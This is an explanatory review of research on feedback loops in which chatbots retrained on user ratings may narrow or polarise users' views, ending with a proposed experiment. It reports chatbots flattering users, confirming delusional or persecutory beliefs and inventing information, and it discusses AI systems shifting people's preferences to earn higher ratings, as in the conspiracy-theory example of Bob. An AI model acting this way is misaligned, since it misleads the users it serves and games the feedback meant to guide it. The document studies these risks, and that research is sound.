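A locked-in value also counts as false if it is off by any amount. If 100 users each make a first measurement that is typically 10 points off, in random directions, their average will typically be only about 1 point off. Locking in that average would do little harm. Lock-in is more dangerous when many users start with the same misconception, because later evidence no longer carries enough weight to correct it.

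In the model, the chatbot learns people's beliefs directly rather than through ratings, and it isn't sycophantic, because it tells everyone the same thing whether or not they agree with it. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking could pull people away from lock-in, as could abilities that a chatbot doesn't acquire from its users.

### What happened when language models played the users?

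Qiu and colleagues, who also looked for signs of lock-in in chatbot usage records, ran a simulation with opinions written in ordinary language. They used a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people and an authority they consulted. The opinions came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The four topics were the quality of public discourse since 2016, population decline, a US Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire.

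In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and issued a summary. The agents believed it was an expert, although its views came entirely from them. They revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. Another model then placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

The agents' opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the agents began in two opposing camps with an average close to 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. Some agents switched sides, while others moved from a blunt claim to a more hedged one. The researchers report that the result held across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

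Double-counting alone doesn't explain why the agents moved to an extreme. In the mathematical model, people's beliefs become fixed at a weighted average of the early evidence, so a group that starts with an average of 0.5 should end up near 0.5. The authority's summaries may have favoured one side, or GPT-4.1-Nano may have had its own leaning, which grew stronger as it reread its own text.

These agents are weak stand-ins for 100 people. They were all copies of one model, so they shared its habits and leanings. Language models also tend to go along with what they read in a prompt, and the prompt told these agents how much to trust the authority. They had no friends, newspapers or experiences to contradict the authority, and the researchers gave them no new evidence during the simulation. How often the agents hedged depended on which language model was used, which suggests the results partly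 reflect the model.

### What if users come to like whatever the chatbot produces?

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model a loop that includes retraining. A generative model offers users several items, such as texts or images, and they choose the ones they like. The developer trains the next version on the chosen items, and users' preferences then move towards what the new version produces.

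Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer, A and B, whose features are perpendicular, meaning that liking one says nothing about liking the other. It gives A 55% of the time, and users' preferences have a weight of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. The model offers answers in pairs. In 30.25% of pairs both answers are A, and in 49.5% there is one of each. When users can choose between A and B, they choose A with probability

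$$\sigma\big(\tau\,(0.55 - 0.45)\big),$$

where the sharpness $\tau$ describes how consistently people pick the answer they like better. With a sharpness of 1, the probability is about 52.5%. The share of A among the chosen answers is then 30.25% + 49.5% × 0.525, or about 56.2%, and a new model trained only on those answers gives A 56.2% of the time.

The developer can also add reference data, which are examples from a fixed outside source that users' choices don't affect. If reference data make up half the training data and are split evenly between A and B, the new share is 53.1%, halfway between 56.2% and 50%.

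Preferences then change as well. If $w$ is the weight on A and $p'$ is A's new share, the next weight is

$$w' = (1-\beta)\,w + \beta\,p',$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction of the distance that preferences move in one round. The table continues the example with and without this drift.

| Training data | Users' preferences | A's share after one round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chosen answers | Fixed | 56.2% | Passes 90% in round 40 |
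| Only chosen answers | Move halfway each round | 56.2% | Passes 90% in round 13 |
| Half chosen, half reference | Move halfway each round | 53.1% | Returns towards 50% |

Without reference data, A takes over even if nobody's preferences change, and changing preferences make this happen about three times as fast. So if a chatbot's answers became more uniform, that would not show that users' preferences had shifted.

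Wei and colleagues call this takeover winner lock-in. They prove that any item can become the only one the model produces and the only one users like, provided no other item has exactly the same features and the model and its users start close enough to that outcome. With two perpendicular items, pairwise choice and a sharpness of 1, their theorem guarantees lock-in only if the leader starts with more than 95% of the output. In the example, 55% is enough, but the theorem doesn't establish how small a lead is enough in general.

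### How much outside data prevents lock-in?

With enough reference data, the model and its users reach the same outcome wherever they start. Wei and colleagues prove this under the condition

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau},$$

where $\eta$ is the share of training data that users chose. $L_p$ limits how much a small change in the model's output can affect the next round's choices, and $L_w$ does the same for a small change in preferences. If the condition holds, any difference between two starting points shrinks in every round until it disappears.

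At a sharpness of 1, $L_p$ is about 139 and $L_w$ about 109, so the condition allows users' choices to make up at most 0.28% of the training data. In the two-answer example, however, a direct calculation shows that the shares return to 50% even when users' choices make up 80% of the data and evenly split reference data makes up the other 20%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case and that developers could use less reference data in practice.

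They also retrained an image generator for 20 rounds on ten kinds of picture, using a formula to simulate users' preferences. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes and the developer trained only on their choices, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real photographs in the training data, the ten categories stayed close to equal in both cases.

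Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round of these experiments, so the takeover came mainly from repeated selection by users whose preferences hardly changed. At the sharpness of 5 used in the experiments, the theorem applies only if users' choices make up less than a ten-billionth of the data. They made up 10% in the successful runs, so reference data can work far outside the range the proof covers.

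Wei and colleagues propose choosing the reference data to protect the items most likely to disappear. In one test, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the images, and assumed that photographs of these were expensive to collect. Evenly mixed reference data fell short of the target when it made up 50% of the training data, but met it at 80%, at a cost of 65,600 units. Their method met the target with 33% reference data, at a cost of 44,043 units.

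A chatbot developer could do something similar by adding good answers from perspectives that users rarely choose. But someone would have to decide which perspectives to protect and how common each should be, and those decisions are harder for opinions about abortion than for pictures of frogs.

The model gives all users one shared set of preferences, so it can't represent users' preferences diverging. It also assumes that people come to like whatever they see more often, but participants in Kirk and colleagues' study gradually tired of a warm chatbot.

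### Why do some models predict polarisation and others homogenisation?

The models differ mainly in whether the chatbot gives everyone the same answer. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot's reply depends on what each user has just said, so two people who both start out 50% sure of a claim can end up on opposite sides. In Qiu and colleagues' model, everyone hears the same estimate. In Wei and colleagues' model, everyone has the same preferences and chooses from the same AI model's output.

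Homogenisation isn't necessarily a sign of harm in these models. In Qiu and colleagues' model, all the users are measuring the same number, so they would eventually agree even if they ignored the chatbot. The harm is that the loop makes them agree on the wrong value. In Chandra and colleagues' model, users would also tend to agree on the truth if the chatbot were impartial, and the harm is that some of them don't reach it.

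Winner lock-in could even polarise people. If the winning answer sides with the user, the chatbot agrees with everyone, and so tells supporters and opponents of a policy opposite things. The outcome would resemble Chandra and colleagues' polarised conversations.

A real chatbot could have both effects, depending on how people talk to it. AISI found that chatbots were far more sycophantic when users made claims than when they asked questions. People who ask neutral questions may therefore all hear the chatbot's usual view and become more alike, while people who state their opinions may hear them confirmed and move apart.

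### Could retraining correct a chatbot instead?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. He considers a model that predicts how people will respond to an item, such as how long they will watch a video, while its predictions also influence those responses. The video's quality is a stable signal, because it doesn't depend on the model. If $f_t$ stands for the model's scores in round $t$ and $f^*$ for the stable signal, retraining gives

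$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the stable signal and $\beta$ is the model's own influence on people's responses (in Wei and colleagues' model, $\beta$ is the speed at which preferences drift). The developer chooses $\delta$, a penalty that keeps the scores from growing too large. If $\beta$ is smaller than $1+\delta$, the scores settle and then rank items by the stable signal, however weak it is.

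Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on its quality. The same numbers can illustrate a chatbot's ratings. Suppose an accurate answer has a quality of 1 and a flattering one a quality of 0, but the first model scores the accurate answer 0 and the flattering one 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.9$ and no penalty, the flattering answer's score falls by 10% in each round. The accurate answer overtakes it in the seventh round, when their scores are about 0.52 and 0.48.

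If the model's influence is stronger, the penalty becomes essential. With $\beta = 2$ and no penalty, the flattering answer's score doubles each round and that answer stays ahead forever. With a penalty of $\delta = 4$, its score shrinks, and the accurate answer takes the lead in the fourth round. Rescaling all the scores to a fixed overall size after each round has a similar effect.

This helps explain why the other models predict lock-in. In Qiu and colleagues' model, users keep receiving new evidence, which is a stable signal, but above the threshold nothing stops their recycled confidence from growing. When Wei and colleagues train only on users' choices, preferences drift towards whatever the trained model produces, so there is no lasting stable signal unless reference data are added.

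Hardt finds a similar benefit when developers train language models on a mixture of real text and text from the previous version. If 10% of the data are real in each round, each new model differs from the real text by 90% as much as the previous one did. Keeping all the old generated text slows the improvement but doesn't stop it, as long as the developer adds the same amount of real text in each round. With no real text, the model stays the same on average, whereas Wei and colleagues' model collapses because its users keep selecting their favourites.

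A stable signal can still be undesirable. If people have always liked hearing that they are right, that preference exists independently of the chatbot, and retraining will fit the chatbot to it. Hardt's result suggests that shifts caused by the chatbot need not keep compounding, which is reassuring about the fourth link. But it doesn't rule out the first two links, in which ratings favour agreement and training increases it.

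The result also changes if the chatbot influences ratings more for some answers than for others. Each answer's final score is its stable signal divided by $(1 + \delta - \text{influence})$, where the influence is specific to that answer. Suppose an accurate answer has a signal of 1 and an influence of 0.5, and a flattering one has a signal of 0.6 and an influence of 0.8. Without a penalty, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.6/0.2 = 3 compared with 1/0.5 = 2, even though people would have preferred the accurate one without the chatbot's influence. A penalty of $\delta = 1$ would put the accurate answer ahead again, at about 0.67 to 0.5.

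### Which preferences should a chatbot serve if it can change them?

What users want may depend on what the chatbot has already done, so developers can't simply avoid this problem by giving users what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with a man called Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one +100. After three theories, his ratings total +100, so a system that maximises the total will convert him.

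Using Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but only if the developer collects them before anyone has influenced him. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he gives his ratings, the system will act to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Collecting new ratings from time to time may not help, because Bob may ask for more conspiracy content. In the loop, new ratings could likewise confirm a change that an earlier version of the chatbot had caused.

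Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences an AI system should serve, and find a serious problem with each.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Changing them pays off if the person approves later |
| Their preferences at the end | Initial objections count for nothing |
| Their preferences at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
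| The preferences they would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on those preferences |
| Their preferences at each moment, without altering how these develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Their preferences right now, ignoring the future | Can still reward influence that works immediately, as clickbait does |
| One set of preferences chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it |
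| Every set of preferences they could come to have | May rule out everything except doing nothing |

The last option allows a system to influence a person only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. This rules out converting Bob to conspiracy theories, and also talking him out of them if he already believes them, because the Bob who believes them would object.

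Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary preference training comes close to serving the preferences people end up with, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has flattered or persuaded them, their rating reflects that influence. The researchers point out that people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem, and they don't conclude that developers should give up.

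## Has narrowing been seen among users of deployed systems?

Usage records contain hints of narrowing, but researchers haven't traced any of it to retraining on users' ratings. In an archive of ChatGPT conversations, the variety of moral, political and religious topics turned downward at each of three switches to a new version. Over one week, Claude strongly reinforced distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and in a separate sample users rated conversations of this kind above average. Users' reactions also shape social media feeds, but most experiments that changed people's feeds barely changed their attitudes.

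### What do the ChatGPT records show?

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, an archive of conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. The archive holds 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over about a year. The researchers expected people's messages to become less varied over time, and to lose variety faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaced an older one.

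They removed 97,809 conversations that opened with the same text as many others, since most of these came from software using the site as a free service. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change", and a clustering program arranged about 5.4 million of these concepts in a hierarchy, from specific concepts to broad groups. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

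To see how the diversity measure works, imagine drawing two concepts at random from users' messages and finding the smallest branch that contains both. Closely related concepts share a small branch, while unrelated ones share only the whole tree. If the tree contains $|T|$ concepts and the smallest shared branch contains $|B|$, diversity is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|B|\,\big]}{\log |T|},$$

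where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pairs. The score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest shared branch always contained 1,000.

Repetition lowers this score sharply. If a tenth of all mentions are of one concept and the rest are unrelated to it and to each other, only 1% of pairs are identical, but the score falls from 1 to about 0.33. A big news story, or a few users who keep returning to one subject, could lower the score even if everyone else's messages stayed as varied as before.

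Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both. They suggest people may have used the stronger and the weaker model for different tasks, but doubt that this explains the large difference in value-laden topics.

### Did new versions bend the trend?

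Many things change over a year, so a trend alone is weak evidence of its cause. Qiu and colleagues therefore used a regression kink design, which tests for a sudden change of slope at a known date. For example, if diversity had been falling by 0.01 a month and began falling by 0.03 a month on the day the site changed versions, the kink would be −0.02. Most other influences, such as gradual growth in the number of users, should change the slope gradually, so a sudden change on that day suggests that the new version caused it.

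On the main measure, the slope of diversity fell significantly at all three switches the researchers could test. A fourth switch apparently came during a four-month gap in the GPT-4 records. A lower slope could mean that diversity fell, or only that it rose more slowly than before.

The researchers repeated the test with five other measures or selections of the data. The results mostly agreed for GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and GPT-4-0125-preview. For GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, only two of the six tests showed a significant downturn, and another, which measured how evenly messages were spread over topics, pointed upward.

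These tests pool everyone's messages, so a change in who was using the site could produce a kink. The researchers therefore compared the most active 1% of users with themselves before and after each switch, adjusting for time, language, conversation length and other factors. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant. On the main measure, which covered 181 users, a version switch was associated with a drop of about 0.12 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of the variation the regression left unexplained. If switches had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time.

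The six estimates also use overlapping conversations by many of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. This regression tests for a lasting drop after each switch, whereas the kink design tests for a change in slope. The regression supports the broad idea that new versions reduce variety, but it doesn't repeat the kink test on individuals.

In an exploratory analysis, diversity fell with use among heavy users but rose among light users. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the rise came from a change in the mix of users, because light users who found the chatbot unhelpful left and those who remained kept finding new uses for it.

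### Are narrower topics the same as narrower views?

The topics people type into a chatbot are not the same as their beliefs. In an example from Qiu and colleagues' instructions to the language model, a user asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it. The model is supposed to list "reality shifting" and "government", along with related ideas such as "conspiracy theory" and "supernatural phenomenon". It would produce the same list for a believer and a sceptic who asked the same questions.

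The measure can also miss real narrowing. If every user came to hold the same opinion on abortion but asked about it as often as before, measured diversity wouldn't change. It can't detect entrenchment either, because a person may become much surer of a view while discussing the same subjects.

A new version may also change what people ask because it can do new things. If it writes better fiction, for example, users might request many more stories on a few religious themes. The trend would then bend at the switch, which is where the kink design tests for an effect. An outside event around the time of a switch could also bend the trend. Two of the three new versions have the same date in their names (0125), so if the site adopted them at about the same time, one event could account for both kinks.

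Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may not have trained the new versions on WildChat conversations. They argue that this doesn't matter if WildChat's users behave like ChatGPT's users in general, because the new versions would still have learned from similar people. But the analysis contains no ratings, and outsiders don't know how much new user feedback went into each version. Even if a new version did make users' topics less varied, that would show only the third link, the chatbot's effect on its users. The researchers call their findings early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops.

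### How often does a chatbot reinforce distorted beliefs?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, comes closer to measuring beliefs. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models sort and grade the conversations, and worked with summaries of groups of similar ones.

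One grade measured whether a conversation could distort the user's picture of reality. The grade was "severe" if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received this grade. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. At the researchers' illustrative volume of 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

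Small grading errors matter a lot when rates are this low. If the grader wrongly marked 0.02% of all conversations as severe, those errors would make up about a quarter of all conversations marked severe. The researchers report that over 95% of grades fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a conversation graded "severe" could still be one a human would grade "moderate". The measured rate of adopted beliefs is probably too low, because people often change their minds without telling the chatbot.

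In most of these conversations, Claude confirmed a suspicion the user brought rather than inventing a false story, and the user then built on the confirmation. In one group of conversations, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Most groups escalated in this way, much like the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

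Some users acted on what they had come to believe, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and most of them still believed it afterward. A person who takes every new event as proof of a plot has become entrenched and probably considers fewer explanations than before. But the study graded conversations for distortion, so it can't show whether people became surer of ordinary political or moral opinions.

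The risk of distortion was also higher in some subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly asks for personal advice.

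### How did users rate these conversations?

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and to those in which they left their moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

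The ratings depended on whether users noticed a problem. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above average. Users who regretted sending a message that Claude wrote for them, for instance, rated the conversation well below average. Users can therefore give bad advice a low rating once they see its consequences, but they have no reason to do so when they still believe the false thing they were told.

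This is the closest usage records come to the missing fourth link, since people whose beliefs had apparently shifted also gave higher ratings. But they were rating the conversation in which the shift happened. The data don't show whether they rewarded agreement more in later conversations, or how they would have rated a more sceptical reply. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because someone who already likes Claude's answers may be more likely to believe them and to click thumbs up.

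Training doesn't necessarily reinforce the kinds of answers that users rate highly. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite bad answers. The reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt, a method called best-of-N selection. Giving it more answers to choose from didn't substantially change the share of chosen answers that confirmed dubious claims or took over users' decisions, so it neither strongly amplified the problem nor corrected it. The result is only a rough guide to ordinary use, because the prompts were unrealistic and the model that graded the answers for these problems was inconsistent.

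### Did the problem grow over time?

The share of the rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, and the share would be expected to rise after new releases if the loop were operating. The share also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase.

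However, the increase happened gradually over several months, not as soon as the models came out. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs or acted against their values also became less common again at the end of the period. The sample may have changed as well. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are complaints about simple errors and 20 (2%) involve distorted beliefs. If better models reduce the complaints to 100, the same 20 conversations make up 3.3% of the remaining 600. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about personal troubles. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any one cause.

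### What do case reports add?

Doctors and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Østergaard and others that connects such conversations with delusional beliefs and real-world harm. These reports show that a spiral into delusion is possible and sometimes has serious consequences. They don't show how common it is, because people don't write case reports about uneventful conversations. Some of these people might have become delusional without a chatbot.

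The rates from Claude.ai don't fill this gap, because they count conversations instead of people. If 48 out of 100,000 conversations show signs of an adopted false belief, those 48 could come from 48 different people or all from one person.

### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds?

Recommender systems also select what people see in feeds on Facebook, YouTube and X. Researchers have changed these feeds for randomly chosen users and then compared their attitudes with those of other users.

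*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment described here, which involved 23,377 American Facebook users around the 2020 presidential election. For three months, some of them saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. These posts made up 36.2% of what they saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including how extreme people's ideology was and whether they believed false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

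The treatment replaced like-minded posts mostly with posts from sources with no clear leaning, and users saw only slightly more from the other side. Much of what they saw also had little to do with politics. For the median American user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a website the researchers built to look like YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. Some participants got two recommendations from each side, and others got three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the opposing side.

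The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals who received them chose a share of liberal videos that was 6 percentage points higher, and conservatives chose a share that was 12 points lower. But attitudes hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the only significant shifts were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved right by 0.05. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and again found no substantial effect. The sessions averaged about 23 minutes, so they can't show what years of slanted recommendations would do.

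In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. According to Nature Asia (2026), the algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets.

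| Experiment | Change in exposure | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 3 months | Like-minded posts at 36.2% instead of 53.7% | None detected on eight measures |
| YouTube replica, about 23 minutes | More videos matching the slant of the previous one | Mostly none, 0.03 to 0.05 on a 0–1 scale in one experiment |
| X, algorithm switched on, 7 weeks | More conservative and activist posts | Shifts of 4.7 and 5.5 percentage points towards conservative positions |
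| X, algorithm switched off, 7 weeks | Chronological feed | No comparable effect |

The last two rows suggest why experiments that remove an influence may find no effect. While the algorithm was on, people began to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those accounts after returning to the chronological feed. Users had presumably seen like-minded posts for years before the Facebook experiment removed them, so its result doesn't show that such posts had never had an effect.

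Part of a feedback loop has also been seen on X. The feed changed whom people followed, which changed what they saw later. As a result, opinions shifted in one direction, as one would expect from a feed that slants the same way for everyone. There was no detectable change in which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm made users feel better about their own political group and worse about the other one right after reading them, compared with posts in chronological order. It is unclear whether such feelings last. The article cites an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram that measured these feelings more generally, between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, and found no significant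 effect of the ranking algorithms.

### Do the results for feeds apply to chatbots?

The small effects of feeds are consistent with the experiments on agreeable chatbots, which also found small effects. In the gun control experiment, extremity rose by 2.68 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is near the limit of what Liu and colleagues could reliably detect, which was 0.02 to 0.04. The Facebook experiment could also have missed a change of that size if opinions on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, because its limit of 0.12 standard deviations would then equal 3 points.

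A chatbot also gives people more concentrated exposure to a political topic than Facebook does. Political posts are a small part of most Facebook feeds, and users can scroll past them. Someone who discusses gun control with a chatbot reads several replies about it, each responding to what they have just said.

A user's own clicks soon change a personalised feed, whereas one user's ratings barely change a chatbot trained on pooled ratings. If people's own choices easily trapped them in ever more extreme views, we would be more likely to see it in personalised feeds. The weak effects found there are therefore somewhat reassuring about chatbots that learn separately from each user, but much less so about a chatbot that learns from everyone.

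Pooled training also makes it harder to detect harm by comparing users. In the Facebook experiment, Nyhan and colleagues changed some users' feeds and left others alone. But a new version of a chatbot reaches all its users, including those a researcher would want as a control group. If it moved everyone's opinions in the same direction, a comparison between two groups of users could show no difference.

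## What experiment would show whether the loop narrows views?

The experiment proposed here would test the whole loop by retraining a chatbot on its users' ratings over several rounds while tracking those users' opinions. Detecting a small effect on opinions would require about 4,000 people to complete the experiment, and detecting an effect half as large would require about four times as many. Researchers could test individual links in the loop with far fewer resources.

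### How would the experiment work?

Researchers randomly assign participants to groups of about 100. For three weeks, the people in a group discuss set topics with their own copy of a small open model and rate its answers. The researchers then give the group a new version, and repeat this for six rounds. The four arms differ in whose ratings the researchers use to train that version:

1. In the frozen arm, everyone keeps the original model.
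2. In the own-ratings arm, each group's ratings train its own next version.
3. In the borrowed-ratings arm, each group gets the versions made for a partner group in the own-ratings arm, so its own ratings have no effect.
4. In the outsider arm, the ratings come from people who have never used the model before, and the researchers recruit new ones for every round.

Every retrained arm uses the same training method and the same number of ratings per version. Outsiders have one short conversation with the current version and rate the replies to their own messages. If they rated replies to other people's messages, the arms would also differ in who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect this affects how strongly raters reward agreement.

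The researchers train each version from the previous one, so agreement can build up even if raters' preferences stay the same. The outsider arm shows how much of the increase happens this way.

### What would each comparison show?

| Comparison | What it isolates | Result that would count against the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider minus frozen | The first three links, with raters the chatbot hasn't influenced | Models don't become more agreeable, or they do and users' views stay the same |
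| Borrowed minus outsider | The fourth link: whether using the chatbot changes how people rate | No difference, or less agreement in the borrowed-ratings arm |
| Own minus borrowed | Whether raters and users have to be the same people | No difference, but this rules out only a loop within a single group |
| Own minus frozen | The combined effect | No difference in users' views |

The first three differences add up to the fourth. In an invented example, the original model agrees with false claims 30% of the time. If outsiders' ratings create a reward gap of 0.2 in every round, agreement reaches 59% after six rounds at optimisation strength 1. If the gap in the own-ratings arm starts at 0.2 and widens by 0.05 each round because the chatbot is changing its raters, agreement reaches 75%. A trial that compared only the own-ratings arm with a frozen arm would find a rise of 45 percentage points.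 Researchers might attribute all of it to the loop, although 29 points would have occurred without any change in the raters.

A non-significant difference would be evidence that the loop doesn't narrow views only if the confidence interval excluded any effect large enough to matter.

The third comparison will probably show the smallest difference. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated a model trained on everyone's earlier ratings 4.33 points higher than a generic one. A model that also adapted to each person's own ratings scored only 1.46 points above that. The models trained on ratings were also 0.5 points more sycophantic on a ten-point scale, and among answers of the same length, participants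 tended to prefer the more sycophantic ones.

*PRISM-X* is the closest precedent for the proposed trial, but it had only one round of retraining and didn't test whether the models changed people's opinions. It offers a hint about the fourth link. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how a chatbot should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences, although the share using chatbots daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. This suggests that people's ideals are fairly stable, but someone who sincerely asks for honesty can still rate flattery higher.

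By 2025, only 2.1% of these participants had never used a language model. So although the outsiders in the proposed trial would be new to this particular model, commercial chatbots may already have influenced their preferences. The trial could detect only changes that happen after it begins.

### What should the researchers measure?

Before the first round and after every round, participants answer questions about the issues they discuss with the chatbot and a few they don't.

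| Outcome | Measurement | Change that would suggest narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 | Movement further towards the side the person already favoured |
| Certainty | How sure they are, from 0 to 100 | A rise without new evidence that would justify it |
| Range of acceptable positions | Which of nine policies, from one extreme to the other, they could accept | Fewer policies |
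| Opposing arguments | Their best case for the other side | Cases that the other side no longer recognises as its own |
| Variance across people | Spread of positions within each group | A fall, which means homogenisation |
| Ratings of fixed answers | Choices between the same agreeing and correcting answers each round | More choices of the agreeing answer |

People who hold the opposing view judge the arguments participants write for it, without knowing which arm each participant was in. Participants earn a small bonus for convincing the judges, which helps separate those who can't state the other side's case from those who don't feel like it.

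In ordinary use, most people share one chatbot, so the variance within a group corresponds to the spread of opinion among that chatbot's users. The variance between groups shows whether chance matters. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so if their average opinions then move apart more in the own-ratings arm than in the outsider arm, small early differences in ratings have probably grown through the loop. Qiu and colleagues' lock-in would also require those differences to persist when participants see good evidence against the view their group has settled on, so the last round could include such evidence.

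To test the raters themselves, the researchers have everyone judge the same pairs of fixed answers and never use these judgements for training. Some of the imaginary users in the prompts share the participant's opinion and others oppose it. Comparing the judgements in these two cases shows whether people have come to reward agreement in general or only agreement with themselves.

People don't choose consistently even when nothing has changed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the inconsistencies in two collections of ratings leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. The proposed trial should therefore repeat some pairs within a single session to measure this inconsistency, and compare any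 change in the own-ratings arm with the change in the frozen arm. If the rate of choosing the agreeing answer rises from 58% to 62% in the frozen arm and from 58% to 63% in the own-ratings arm, retraining explains only 1 point of the 5-point rise.

The wording of the rating question also matters. In the four-week British trial, Kirk and colleagues found that the warm chatbots became less appealing over time, but ratings of their helpfulness stayed stable. Researchers who ask only about enjoyment could mistake boredom with a chatbot's style for a change in how much people value agreement.

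### What else could look like narrowing?

People who give an unusually extreme answer one week tend to give a more moderate one the next, even if their opinion hasn't changed. This is called regression to the mean. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* recommends an analysis that adjusts final scores for initial ones. Suppose one group starts 4 points higher by chance, initial and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, and the chatbot has no effect. That group will on average finish 2.8 points higher. Comparing final scores alone would suggest an effect of +2.8 and comparing changes would suggest −1.2, while the adjusted analysis would give the correct answer of zero.

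To avoid scale ceilings, the researchers can give each participant issues on which they scored between 20 and 80 in a screening survey. But choosing issues by their scores brings back regression to the mean, so everyone has to answer again before the first round, and only that second answer should count as the baseline.

Answering the same questions seven times may also change people's answers. All four groups answer equally often, which removes most of this problem from comparisons between them. To check for any remaining effect, the researchers can ask a randomly chosen third of each group for their opinions only at the start and end. If these people's final opinions differ from the others', the repeated questions had an effect.

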